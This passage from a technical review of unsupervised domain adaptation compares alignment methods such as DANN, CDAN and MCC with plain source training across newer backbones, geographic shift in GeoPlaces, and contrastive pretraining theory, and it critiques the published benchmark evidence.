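| DANN | 86.6 / 86.7 | 82.0 / 80.4 | 49.4 / 48.8 | 68.4 / 66.2 |
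| CDAN | 88.4 / 89.5 | 84.3 / 83.7 | 50.4 / 51.2 | 81.5 / 82.5 |
| AFN | 85.7 / 85.5 | 79.9 / 77.7 | 46.4 / 46.7 | 78.9 / 79.7 |
| MDD | 86.5 / 86.4 | 83.6 / 78.8 | 41.5 / 42.8 | 81.1 / 82.5 |
| MCC | 88.3 / 88.9 | 66.7 / 78.8 | 47.1 / 45.6 | 79.5 / 79.8 |

On the three datasets with style shifts, DANN beat ERM by 3 to 9 points, and CDAN beat ERM by 5 to 12. The gains were substantial with both backbones, so alignment still helped a large backbone on the kind of shift where alignment had looked strong before.

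On wildlife cameras, DANN scored 13 points below ERM with Swin-L and 15 below with ConvNeXt-XL, while CDAN matched ERM or slightly beat it. DANN can therefore do much worse than ERM even with a strong backbone. The results don't show that DANN gets worse as the backbone improves, because the WILDS 2.0 study, in which it tied with ERM on iWildCam with a ResNet-50, used macro F1 and a different tuning procedure. As in that study, none of the unlabelled images came from the test cameras. They came from 32 others, so DANN was matching the source data to cameras it wasn't tested on.

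The DomainNet averages hide large drops in accuracy on quick drawings. With Swin-L, MCC gained 4.5 points on average across the other four styles but fell from 11.2% to 3.0% on quick drawings. MDD fell to 2.8% on the same drawings, though with ConvNeXt-XL it stayed level with ERM at 11.4%. MCC was just as erratic on birds, losing 6 points with one backbone and gaining 7 with the other. The paper gives no standard deviations, so it is hard to say how much of this another run would reproduce.

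#### A probable error in the table

Kim and colleagues report that every adaptation method badly reduced accuracy on one shift, from photographs to clip art in Office-Home. This appears to be a mistake. For Swin-L, the ERM rows in their table of adaptation results list 74.3% on art and 83.4% on clip art, but their earlier table and two appendix tables list 83.4% on art and 74.3% on clip art. The figures for ConvNeXt-XL are swapped in the same way.

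With the columns in the right order, ERM scores 74.3% on clip art with Swin-L, while the five methods score between 77.6% and 81.9%. All five also beat ERM on clip art with ConvNeXt-XL, by 4 to 11 points. The error only swaps two numbers within a row, so the averages stay the same. The paper's evidence of negative transfer therefore comes from iWildCam, quick drawings, MDD on DomainNet and MCC on birds, not from Office-Home.

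#### Tuning

Poor tuning could explain some of the weak results, because the usual settings of these methods come from work on ResNets. Kim and colleagues tested this by varying one setting of CDAN and one of MCC on the shift from photographs to clip art. Small and large networks did best at the same values, and the large networks were less sensitive to the choice. The standard deviation of accuracy across the values was 4.2 points with Swin-L and 8.3 with the smaller Swin-S. The test covers only two methods and one shift, so it doesn't rule out bad settings for MDD on DomainNet or DANN on wildlife.

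For ERM, they normally chose the optimizer and learning rate on held-out source images. For smaller networks on CUB and iWildCam, they used target labels instead, because high source accuracy sometimes went with very low target accuracy. This oracle selection favours the weaker backbones, so if anything the comparison understates the benefit of a stronger one. They found that source and target accuracy agreed better for the large networks, which would be a practical advantage for a team without target labels.

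### Five backbones of the same size

Kim and colleagues changed the backbone's size, design and pretraining data together. In UDA-Bench, Kalluri and colleagues separated these factors better by comparing networks that were all pretrained on ImageNet-1K. They compared ResNet-50 with four newer networks of 22 to 30 million parameters: Swin-V2-tiny, ConvNeXt-tiny, DeiT-III-small and ResMLP-small, which uses neither convolution nor attention.

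The framework gives every method the same batch size, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, augmentation and two-layer classifier. Only the image width and the settings specific to each adaptation method, such as the weight of its loss, differ. Swin takes images 256 pixels wide, and the other backbones take 224.

The table gives ERM's target accuracy on four shifts:

| Backbone | DomainNet, photographs to clip art | Office-Home, art to product photographs | CUB, photographs to drawings | GeoPlaces, USA to Asia |
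|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.9 | 53.3 | 52.6 | 36.1 |
| ResMLP | 46.6 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 50.8 | 70.8 | 52.7 | 40.3 |
| DeiT | 50.8 | 67.2 | 56.4 | 40.3 |
| Swin | 55.5 | 72.6 | 58.9 | 42.5 |

Swin was best on all four datasets. On DomainNet, ERM with Swin scored 55.5%, one point more than the best adaptation method with a ResNet-50. Swin and ResNet-50 are nearly the same size and were pretrained on the same labelled images, so this result is better evidence than ConvNeXt-XL's win that changing the backbone can raise accuracy more than adding an adaptation loss.

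The size of the improvement is less certain. When Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with an earlier version of the same small Swin on the same shift, ERM gained about 5 points instead of 11. The newer version, the larger images and the training recipe could each account for part of the difference.

#### Changes in the ranking of methods

The best adaptation method also depends on the backbone. On the shift from photographs to clip art, CDAN was the best method with Swin, ConvNeXt and DeiT, but MCC was best with ResMLP. PMTrans, a method designed for transformers, did worse than CDAN on DomainNet and worse than DALN on birds when all three used DeiT. Some of PMTrans's published lead over older methods must therefore have come from comparing a transformer with ResNets.

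Kim and colleagues found similar reversals. In the published Office-Home results for ResNet-50, MDD led CDAN by 2 points and DANN by almost 8. With Swin-L, CDAN led MDD by 2 points, and DANN was level with MDD. MCC had the best record of the five methods on ResNets, but CDAN, which is two years older, beat it on both large backbones in almost every average.

Rankings of methods on ResNet-50 are therefore a poor guide to which one to use with a newer backbone. They also depend on the implementation. In the supplement to UDA-Bench, Kalluri and colleagues report that AFN and MCD did worse than ERM in most cases, and that the gap grew with newer backbones. But in experiments by Kim and colleagues, AFN beat ERM on all three datasets with style shifts.

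### How much of the gain is left

Kalluri and colleagues found that the best method's gain over ERM was smaller with stronger backbones. From photographs to clip art, the gain was 20% of ERM's accuracy with ResNet-50, 10% with DeiT and 7% with Swin. From art to product photographs, it fell from 18% with ResNet-50 to 8% with Swin. They saw the same trend on VisDA and CUB, and on a set of photographs with artificial snow.

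This measure exaggerates the decline, because the same improvement is a smaller percentage of a higher baseline. An increase of 5 points is a 10% gain when ERM scores 50%, but only about a 6% gain when it scores 80%. The share of ERM's errors that adaptation removes is also a useful measure. When ERM scores 80%, an increase of 5 points removes a quarter of its errors.

The next table gives ERM's accuracy, the gain over ERM in points, and the share of errors removed, before and after the backbone or pretraining changes. The first four rows use the best method in each UDA-Bench experiment. The gains in the first two rows are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. The last row uses CDAN, with figures from Kim and colleagues.

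| Shift | Change | ERM | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, photographs to clip art | ResNet-50 to Swin | 44.9 → 55.5 | 9.0 → 3.9 | 16% → 9% |
| Office-Home, art to product photographs | ResNet-50 to Swin | 53.3 → 72.6 | 9.6 → 5.8 | 21% → 21% |
| CUB, photographs to drawings | ImageNet to iNaturalist pretraining | 50.2 → 58.8 | 12.7 → 8.7 | 26% → 21% |
| DomainNet, photographs to clip art | iNaturalist to ImageNet pretraining | 33.8 → 41.5 | 4.9 → 9.3 | 7% → 16% |
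| Office-Home, photographs to three other styles | ResNet-50 to Swin-L | 64.1 → 82.8 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 16% → 33% |

On the first shift, adaptation gained fewer points with Swin and removed a smaller share of the errors. From art to product photographs, it also gained fewer points but removed about the same share of the errors, so the smaller gain there may only mean that ERM left fewer errors to correct.

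In the fourth row, by contrast, switching from iNaturalist to ImageNet pretraining improved ERM and nearly doubled the gain from adaptation. iNaturalist is a collection of wildlife photographs, so a network pretrained on it is a poor starting point for recognizing household objects. Adaptation probably helped more with the ImageNet backbone because many of these methods rely on the model's own predictions for the target, which are more useful when more of them are right.

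The last row shows no decline in points, but its ResNet-50 result for CDAN comes from an older codebase. With the same training recipe as ERM, CDAN might have gained more on ResNet-50, and the row would then show a decline.

A plausible reason for gains to shrink is that good pretraining already removes some of the difference between domains that alignment is meant to remove. Kim and colleagues plotted features from each backbone before any fine-tuning. Photographs and clip art formed separate groups in ResNet-50's features but overlapped in those of ConvNeXt-XL and Swin-L, which also separated the classes better. These plots compress hundreds of dimensions or more into two, so they are only suggestive.

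Tuning may be another reason. Kalluri and colleagues trained every backbone with the same optimizer and initial learning rate, and note that transformers might do better with a different optimizer. Changing it would affect ERM as well as adaptation, so it isn't clear whether the gains would grow or shrink. They also used the test set to decide when to stop training, which probably makes the surviving gains look somewhat larger than they would be in a real deployment.

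### Most of the unlabelled data adds little

UDA-Bench tested whether more unlabelled target images could recover any gain from adaptation that is lost with a stronger backbone. It gave each method 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or all of the unlabelled target images, with three random seeds for each amount.

When adapting from photographs to clip art, every method came within about 1 point of its full-data accuracy with a quarter of the target images. From paintings to photographs, accuracy levelled off at 10 to 15% of the images, and PMTrans with a DeiT backbone needed only about 10%. These samples preserved the class frequencies, which requires target labels, but Kalluri and colleagues found similar results with random sampling, where most methods lost no accuracy with half the images.

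They suggest that the domain classifier is partly responsible. Its accuracy at telling source from target also stopped improving with about a quarter of the images, so more images added little to the training signal it gave the featurizer. That would explain the results for DANN and CDAN, but methods without a domain classifier levelled off too.

The conflict that Kalluri and colleagues see with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues is smaller than it seems. The theory's full bound has a term that shrinks as the number of target examples grows, because more examples reduce the error in estimating the divergence between the domains. But they do not reduce $\beta$, the error that remains even for the best single classifier. Once the divergence estimate is good enough, the bound gives no reason to expect further improvement.

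In the supplementary experiments, using all of the available labelled photographs instead of half raised accuracy on clip art by about 9 points on average, while doubling the unlabelled clip art raised it by less than half a point. A team with a labelling budget may therefore gain more from labels, even from the wrong domain, than from more unlabelled target images. The comparison is limited because all the methods kept the settings their inventors had chosen for the full data.

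### From American scenes to Asian ones

The UDA-Bench results so far are for changes of style. GeoPlaces tests a change of geography, which a deployed model could encounter. A network learns to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as living rooms, markets and castles, from photographs taken in the United States and is then tested on photographs taken in Asia. *GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) introduced GeoPlaces along with GeoImNet, a similar test with 600 kinds of object.

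They split the difference between the two places into three parts. If $b$ is the background of an image, $f$ the objects in the foreground and $y$ the label, and if background and foreground are independent for a given label, then

$$P(b,f,y)=P(b\mid y)\,P(f\mid y)\,P(y)$$

The first factor is a difference in the surroundings of the same kind of scene, such as kitchens with different walls and floors. The second is a difference in the design of objects, such as candles with different shapes. The third is a difference in how common some scenes are, such as baseball stadiums, which are more common in the United States. These differences are not a single change of style that alignment could remove.

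With a ResNet-50, ERM trained on US scenes scored 36.3% on Asian scenes. DANN scored 29.6%, CDAN 30.5%, and MemSAC, the best of eight adaptation methods, 34.7%. Training on labelled Asian scenes gave 49.6%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. All eight methods also scored below ERM when transferring from Asia to the United States, and in both directions on GeoImNet. The smallest of these 32 gaps were well under a point and could be chance.

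#### Better pretraining helps, adaptation does not

Kalluri and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50s that had learned from one million labelled images of different kinds. Places-205 is a collection of scenes. The table gives accuracy on Asian scenes:

| Pretraining | ERM | ToAlign | MemSAC | MDD | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 34.6 | 30.4 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 26.9 |
| Places-205 | 42.0 | 34.9 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 36.2 |
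| iNaturalist | 31.5 | 26.8 | 30.0 | 26.8 | 24.7 |

On GeoPlaces, pretraining on scenes raised ERM by 7.4 points without any unlabelled target images. It also helped all four adaptation methods, but they stayed below ERM in every row, so the better choice there was to change the pretraining and leave out adaptation. Kalluri and colleagues describe suitable pretraining as complementary to adaptation. This was true on birds, where adaptation still added 5 to 9 points after pretraining on iNaturalist.

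Some of that 7.4-point improvement probably comes from extra labels for the same task. GeoPlaces takes its 205 classes from Places-205, so the network had already learned to name those scenes. Kalluri and colleagues removed all GeoPlaces images from Places-205, but GeoPlaces includes only images with a known location, so some of the images left in Places-205 may also show Asian scenes.

Self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, gave similar results. MemSAC beat ERM on GeoPlaces with only one of nine self-supervised backbones, by 0.6 points.

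A better network design barely narrowed the accuracy gap between American and Asian scenes. Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin raised ERM's accuracy by 6.4 points on Asian scenes and 5.9 on American ones, so the gap only shrank from 21.1 points to 20.6. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker fine-tuned much larger models, including one pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. These were more accurate, but still did worse on images from Asia than the same models trained on Asian labels.

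#### Possible reasons for the losses

One possible explanation is how the images were collected, which has little to do with geography. The unlabelled Asian images came from searching Flickr for tags in several languages, while the Asian test images came from Places-205, whose labels people had checked. An alignment method could therefore have matched the source to web images that differ from the test images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the unlabelled American images came from the same collection as the American test images, and with America as the target, the best method still scored only 17.8%, against 21.0% for ERM.

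Label shift is another likely cause, since the common classes differ between the two places. On a subset with roughly equal class sizes, ERM's accuracy fell by 12.9 points from the United States to Asia, instead of 20.1. The subset left out about a quarter of the classes, which may have made the task easier, and the experiment did not include any adaptation methods. The result suggests that unequal class sizes cause some of the drop, but it does not show whether alignment would work if they were equal.

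### Newer backbones and other tasks

Later work has repeated the comparison with stronger backbones, mostly on tasks other than image classification. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) used DINOv2-L, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, to label every pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian, car and so on. The score, mIoU, is the area where the prediction and the truth agree on a class divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over classes.

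The adaptation method is a form of self-training. A teacher network labels the target images for a student network, which must also predict correctly when parts of an image are hidden. Another loss keeps the student's features close to those of the pretrained network. The method doesn't match source features to target features as DANN does, so the results are about adaptation in general.

ERM used the same architecture. Both were tested on Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes:

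| Labelled source data | ERM | Adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic dataset | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 |
| Three synthetic datasets, including SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | 4.9 |
| Three synthetic datasets, including UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 1.8 |
| One real dataset | 77.7 | 80.3 | 2.6 |
| Three real datasets | 83.0 | 82.7 | -0.3 |

The backbone is the same in every row, so better source data alone reduced the gain. With three real datasets, the gain disappeared. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that gains vanish. But ERM trained on those datasets was already only 2 points below a model trained on all the Cityscapes labels, so adaptation had very little left to add.

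Adaptation also reduced the harm from a poor choice of source data. Using SynScapes instead of UrbanSyn lowered ERM's score by 3.8 points but adaptation's by only 0.7. A team that doesn't know which synthetic dataset resembles its target might value this smaller drop more than the average gain.

Englert and colleagues found, as UDA-Bench had, that extra unlabelled target images usually made little difference. In most of their comparisons the score changed by half a point or less, although with SynScapes, adding images from four other collections raised it by 1.4 points. Labels again helped more. Fine-tuning on 186 labelled Cityscapes images raised ERM from 79.7 to 83.0, higher than adaptation had reached without labels. Adaptation with the same 186 labelled images reached 85.1, the same score as training on all the labelled Cityscapes images.

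*Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar decline on the same kind of task. Its method aligns features with class prototypes from a DINO model, and this helped an older convolutional network more than a transformer. Overall, the method also added less to stronger adaptation baselines.

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes one exception, SDAT, an addition to adversarial training that makes the solution smoother. On VisDA it improved CDAN by about 1.5 points with a ResNet-101 and by 4.9 with a vision transformer. Because these gains are measured against CDAN rather than ERM, they don't show that adaptation as a whole gained more on the transformer. They do suggest that adversarial methods can be less accurate than they could be on newer backbones when their training recipe stays the same.

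#### Backbones that stay frozen

Many teams now leave the backbone unchanged and train only a small network on its features. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) tested DANN and MMD in this setting. They trained on positive and negative reviews of products and restaurants, then classified movie reviews and financial news. The backbones included FinBERT, a small model already trained on financial text, and three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a general text model.

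On movie reviews, no combination of losses noticeably improved on ERM with any backbone. On financial news, results depended on the backbone. The smallest Qwen model had a macro F1 of 0.309 with ERM, 0.389 with DANN and 0.637 with DANN and MMD together. FinBERT had a macro F1 of 0.902 with ERM, which fell to 0.796 with DANN. Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the backbone lacks knowledge of the target domain and can do harm when it already has that knowledge.

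That hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The financial test set has only 93 examples, and most results come from a single run. ERM's score of 0.309 is close to the 0.28 that a classifier would get by calling every example negative, so the large gain may mostly reflect how badly the baseline failed. The largest Qwen model scored only 0.421 with ERM, well below the middle one's 0.632, which backbone strength alone doesn't explain.

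Frozen backbones don't remove the problem of unequal class frequencies either. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested fifteen frozen encoders on blood-cell images from different sources. Standardizing the target features, which needs no labels, helped when the cell types were equally common. It lowered the score by 0.07 with the mix of cells a clinic would see, where one type of white blood cell dominates.

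## Contrastive pre-training: transfer without matching the domains

The backbones in the previous section were mostly pretrained on other people's images. A team can also pretrain on its own unlabelled images, from both source and target, and then fine-tune on the labelled source images. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Connect, Not Collapse* that this does about as well as DANN on changes of style and better on some other shifts. The method doesn't try to make the two domains look alike, and they remain easy to tell apart in the resulting features. This challenges the idea behind feature alignment, that a model transfers well because its features hide the difference between the domains.

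### Pretraining on both domains, fine-tuning on one

The method has three steps:

1. Pool the unlabelled source and target images, without recording which domain each came from.
2. Make altered copies of every image by cropping, recolouring and blurring it at random. Train the network to give two copies of the same image (a positive pair) similar features, and copies of different images different features.
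3. Add a classifier and train it on the labelled source images, as in ERM.

SwAV, the version Shen and colleagues used most, does the second step slightly differently. It assigns each copy to one of a set of learned prototypes and trains the network to predict one copy's assignment from the other copy.

The alterations are severe. A crop can keep as little as 8% of an image, and recolouring can remove all the colour. The result might be a small grey patch of fur that could have come from a photograph or a painting, and from a cat or a dog. The theory below depends on such overlaps between domains and between classes.

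### Results from random starting weights

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks. The first uses 40 of DomainNet's classes in four styles (photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art), which gives 12 source-target pairs. The next two, Living-17 and Entity-30, come from ImageNet, and the source and target contain different subtypes of the same classes. For example, the class "ape" might have gibbons in one domain and gorillas in the other. The last task uses STL-10 as the source and CIFAR-10 as the target, two collections of small images that share nine classes.

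None of the networks started from ImageNet weights. The numbers in the table are target accuracies, and "strong" augmentation means the augmentations that contrastive pretraining uses.

| Method | Augmentation | DomainNet, 12 pairs | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Standard | 26.7 | 60.2 | 52.7 | 44.8 |
| ERM | Strong | 37.7 | 63.3 | 52.5 | 57.4 |
| DANN | Standard | 38.4 | 65.6 | 57.5 | 46.8 |
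| DANN | Strong | 45.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| SENTRY | Standard | 31.6 | 75.5 | 56.1 | 53.8 |
| SENTRY | Strong | 25.8 | 74.5 | 58.9 | 43.7 |
| Contrastive pretraining | Strong | 44.9 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 75.4 |
| The same, with extra domains | Strong | 51.7 | 82.0 | 65.9 | – |

On DomainNet, contrastive pretraining beat DANN trained with standard augmentation by 6.5 points, but DANN was 0.9 points ahead when both used the same augmentation. DANN also beat ERM by 8 points with equal augmentation, making this one of the better results for alignment on a change of style.

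Pretraining and DANN nearly tied overall, but their results differed widely depending on the target domain. Pretraining did better on all three pairs with photographs as the target, by 14 points on average. DANN did better on all six pairs with sketches or clip art as the target, by about 9 points.

Pretraining had a clearer lead on the other tasks. It beat DANN by about 4 points on Living-17 and Entity-30, though SENTRY matched it on Living-17. It beat DANN by 20 points on transfer from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, using a model pretrained on CIFAR images with SimCLR, another contrastive method. But DIRT-T, an older method that adds self-training to adversarial alignment, had already reached 75.3% on that task.

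The network in the bottom row also saw unlabelled images from additional domains, so the comparison is not fair. But the row does show that a team can pretrain once on all its domains and then fine-tune for any of them, which is a practical advantage of pretraining.

Model selection favoured the methods competing with SwAV. Shen and colleagues chose settings for ERM, DANN and SENTRY by target test accuracy, a form of oracle selection, and trained them for almost twice as many epochs as SwAV. They tuned SwAV slightly, using only its training loss. With the number of epochs matched as closely as possible, DANN scored 45.0% on DomainNet, still level with SwAV. When they also used target labels to pick DANN's best checkpoint, it reached 48.1%.

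Other contrastive methods did worse on DomainNet. MoCo-V3 scored 41.6% and MoCo-V2 32.9%, which is below ERM with strong augmentation, although neither was tuned for this dataset.

These experiments also provide little evidence about how the methods compare when training starts from a pretrained backbone. DANN led SwAV by 10 points here on the shift from photographs to sketches, but by only about 1 point in the WILDS 2.0 study, where both started from ImageNet weights and had to separate 345 classes.

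### The benefit comes from the target images

The WILDS results left open how much of SwAV's gain on the tumour task came from the target images. On Living-17 and Entity-30, Shen and colleagues pretrained on each domain separately:

| Images used for pretraining | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Target only | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| Both | 75.1 | 62.0 |

Pretraining on source images alone did no better than ERM with strong augmentation, which scored 63.3% and 52.5%. Pretraining on target images alone kept most of the gain. The contrastive loss therefore helps by letting the network learn from target images.

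### The domains stay easy to tell apart

Shen and colleagues measured how well each method had matched the domains by training a linear classifier on features from the frozen, trained networks to separate source from target images of the same class. A lower error means the domains are easier to tell apart, and guessing would give an error of about 50%.

| Features | DomainNet | Living-17 |
|---|---|---|
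| SwAV | 7.5% | 12.7% |
| DANN, strong augmentation | 13.6% | 18.0% |

In SwAV's DomainNet features, two domains were about as easy to tell apart as two classes, for which the error was 7.0%. SwAV still matched DANN's accuracy, although the reasoning behind alignment implies that a classifier trained on one domain should do badly on the other when the domains are this easy to tell apart.

DANN's features were not domain-invariant either. A classifier told the domains apart with an error of 13.6%, far from chance, although DANN is trained to push this error towards chance. The divergence estimate $2(1-2\epsilon)$ is 1.70 for SwAV and 1.45 for DANN, and either value would make Ben-David and colleagues' bound trivial. Both are only rough estimates of the divergence in the bound, because they were computed one class at a time, while the bound compares all source images with all target images.

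DANN did not reach higher target accuracy on the pairs of domains whose features it made harder to tell apart. The domain classifier's error on DANN's features was 7.7% from photographs to sketches and 20.7% from paintings to photographs, but target accuracy was almost the same, at 50.8% and 50.5%. The correlation between classifier error and target accuracy, calculated from Shen and colleagues' published figures for all 12 pairs, is about 0.2. With so few pairs, which also vary in difficulty, this can't be distinguished from no relationship.

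### Four images

Shen and colleagues explain the result with a tiny dataset containing a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Only the sketches have labels, and the photos are the target. Random alterations can turn any image into any other, with different probabilities. The connectivity of two images is the probability that they form a positive pair, that is, that both arise as altered copies of the same original. There are four connectivities:

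- $\rho$ links an image to itself.
- $\alpha$ links images of the same class in different domains, such as the clock sketch and the clock photo.
- $\beta$ links images of different classes in the same domain, such as the two sketches.
- $\gamma$ links images that differ in both, such as the clock sketch and the butterfly photo.

With the images in the order above, the connectivities form a four-by-four matrix made of two repeated blocks:

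$$A=\begin{pmatrix}P&Q\\ Q&P\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}\rho&\beta\\ \beta&\rho\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha&\gamma\\ \gamma&\alpha\end{pmatrix}$$

Block $P$ holds the connectivities within a domain, and block $Q$ those between sketches and photos.

The theory uses a simplified contrastive loss. Minimizing it with $k$ features is the same as finding the best rank-$k$ approximation to $A$, so the network keeps the $k$ eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues. The four eigenvectors are simple patterns of signs. The last column gives their eigenvalues for connectivities in the ratio $\rho:\alpha:\beta:\gamma = 10:3:4:1$.

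| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 18 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | $\rho-\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ | 10 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 8 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | $\rho-\alpha-\beta+\gamma$ | 4 |

A network with three features has to drop one pattern. The class eigenvalue exceeds the mixed one by $2(\alpha-\gamma)$, and the domain eigenvalue exceeds it by $2(\beta-\gamma)$. The network therefore drops the mixed pattern when

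$$\min(\alpha,\beta)>\gamma$$

In words, an alteration must be less likely to change both class and domain than to change either one alone.

Each remaining feature is a pattern multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Leaving out the constant feature, and up to a common scale, the domain and class features are $(3.2,\,2.8)$ for the clock sketch, $(3.2,\,-2.8)$ for the butterfly sketch, $(-3.2,\,2.8)$ for the clock photo and $(-3.2,\,-2.8)$ for the butterfly photo. The two sketches differ only in the class feature, so a maximum-margin classifier trained on them uses only that feature. It classifies both photos correctly, even though the domain feature separates sketches from photos perfectly.

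Swapping two of the values, so that $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=3$, lowers the class eigenvalue to 4 and raises the mixed one to 8, so the network drops the class pattern instead. The mixed pattern still separates the two sketches, but its signs are reversed for the photos, so the classifier gets both photos wrong. DANN's training losses cannot rule out the same kind of reversal. Contrastive pretraining avoids it only if the alterations link clock sketches to clock photos more often than to butterfly photos.

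### From four images to a theorem

Theorem 1 in the paper extends the argument to many classes, with $n$ images of each class in each domain. Two images are linked at random, with probability $\rho$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\gamma$ depending on their classes and domains. The theorem assumes that $\rho$ is the largest of the four and $\gamma$ the smallest, and that the network has one more feature than there are classes. For large enough $n$ and suitable regularization, a linear classifier trained on source features has a target error of at most a constant divided by $n$, with probability at least 99.9%. The constant grows as the gap between $\gamma$ and the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shrinks.

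Under the same conditions, some linear classifier can tell the domains apart with an error that also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The features can therefore become perfectly transferable even as the domains become perfectly separable.

A second construction compares contrastive pretraining with ERM and DANN. It has eight images in a ring of four pairs, and each pair contains one image from each class. One pair is the source and the other three are the target. Alterations can turn an image into one from its own pair or a neighbouring pair, but not into one from the opposite pair.

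ERM's loss never involves the pair opposite the source, so ERM can label it either way. DANN can match the domains equally well with that pair's classes swapped, because each point in feature space still holds the same mix of source and target images. Either method can therefore minimize its loss while mislabeling two of the six target images, an error of one third. Contrastive pretraining links the opposite pair to the source through the pairs in between, and it makes no errors if $\alpha>\beta+\gamma$ and $\gamma$ is the smallest of the connectivities. The construction proves only that DANN can fail this way, since correct labels minimize its loss equally well.

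### Testing the connectivity explanation

Shen and colleagues estimated each connectivity on real images by training a network to tell two groups of altered images apart. A higher error means the two groups overlap more.

| Dataset | One class, two domains ($\alpha$) | Two classes, one domain ($\beta$) | Both different ($\gamma$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 27.4% | 32.9% | 25.1% |
| Living-17 | 36.6% | 21.4% | 19.6% |

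$\gamma$ was the smallest on both datasets, as the theory requires, but on DomainNet it was only about 2 points below $\alpha$. The researchers then used the ratios to predict SwAV's accuracy on the 12 DomainNet pairs, relative to the worst source for the same target:

$$\text{relative accuracy}\approx(\alpha/\gamma)^{14.9}\,(\beta/\gamma)^{2.7}$$

The formula explained most of the variation ($R^2=0.78$). It fit MoCo-V2 about as well (0.79) and MoCo-V3 less well (0.60). It fit DANN poorly (0.23 to 0.51) and SENTRY hardly at all, so it isn't just a general measure of how hard each pair is.

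The fit of 0.78 is weaker evidence than it appears. Both exponents come from the same 12 pairs, and four of those pairs serve as the reference for their own target. With an exponent of 14.9, a 1% error in $\alpha/\gamma$ also changes the prediction by 16%.

Shen and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by intervening directly on the pretraining data. On four classes from Living-17, they pretrained only on the images whose domain a classifier predicted most confidently, which should connect the domains least. This reduced target accuracy by 4% to 16% compared with pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

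They also checked whether class and domain occupy separate directions in SwAV's features, as they do in the four-image example. On DomainNet, the weights of class and domain classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.018, about the same as two random directions in a space with that many dimensions. The average similarity between source-trained and target-trained classifiers for the same class was 0.19. The source classifier is therefore partly aligned with the one trained on target labels, but still far from it.

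### Where the assumptions may fail

The theorem assumes that every image of a class in a domain is equally likely to connect to the others, and that all classes are equally common. Neither assumption holds for wildlife cameras, and SwAV did worse than ERM on iWildCam. Shen and colleagues suggest that connectivity might explain this failure. One possible reason is that small crops from a fixed camera mostly show the background, so they link different species at that camera but do little to link the same species across cameras.

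The condition on $\beta$ matters less than the condition on $\alpha$. Shen and colleagues describe follow-up work that proves transfer in a more general setting and requires only $\alpha>\gamma$. In the four-image example, this condition is enough even if the network keeps both the class pattern and the mixed pattern. A classifier trained on the sketches then uses both, but the class pattern outweighs the mixed one on photos.

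Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, describe a case that violates the original condition. Suppose every source photograph of a cow shows grass, every source photograph of a camel shows sand, and the alterations never hide the background completely. The two source classes never overlap, so $\beta=0$. In the target, either animal can appear on either background, so a source cow on grass can resemble a target camel on grass, and $\gamma$ is above zero. Pretraining does not favor discarding the background, and a classifier trained on source labels will use it.

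### Adding self-training

Garg and colleagues found that self-training can correct much of this problem. They first pretrained with SwAV on source and target images, or with SimCLR on the CIFAR task. They then ran FixMatch from the pretrained weights, using the same unlabelled images. They tested eight shifts, starting from random weights before pretraining each time, and chose settings on held-out source data. The table gives target accuracy on three of the shifts and the average over all eight. The FMoW figures are average accuracies over two later periods, not accuracies in the worst region.

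| Method | VisDA | FMoW | Living-17 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.9 | 56.5 | 60.3 | 48.9 |
| Self-training | 38.0 | 56.8 | 71.3 | 57.0 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 63.5 | 61.8 | 74.1 | 62.4 |
| Both | 70.1 | 65.3 | 82.2 | 67.6 |

Combining self-training with contrastive pretraining beat the better of the two alone on every shift, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. When labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution, self-training added only 0.8 points to contrastive pretraining, so most of the extra gain depends on a shift. As on Living-17 and Entity-30, contrastive pretraining needed the target images, and its average fell to 54.1% when it used source images alone. The experiments did not include DANN or CORAL, so they don't show how alignment would compare or what it would add after pretraining.

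To find out why the two methods complement each other, the researchers froze each network and fitted two linear classifiers to its features, one with source labels and one with target labels. Contrastive pretraining raised the accuracy of the target-trained classifier by about 14 points, so it had improved the features. The source-trained classifier still did clearly worse than the target-trained one, so the transfer was imperfect. Self-training mostly narrowed that gap and changed the features little.

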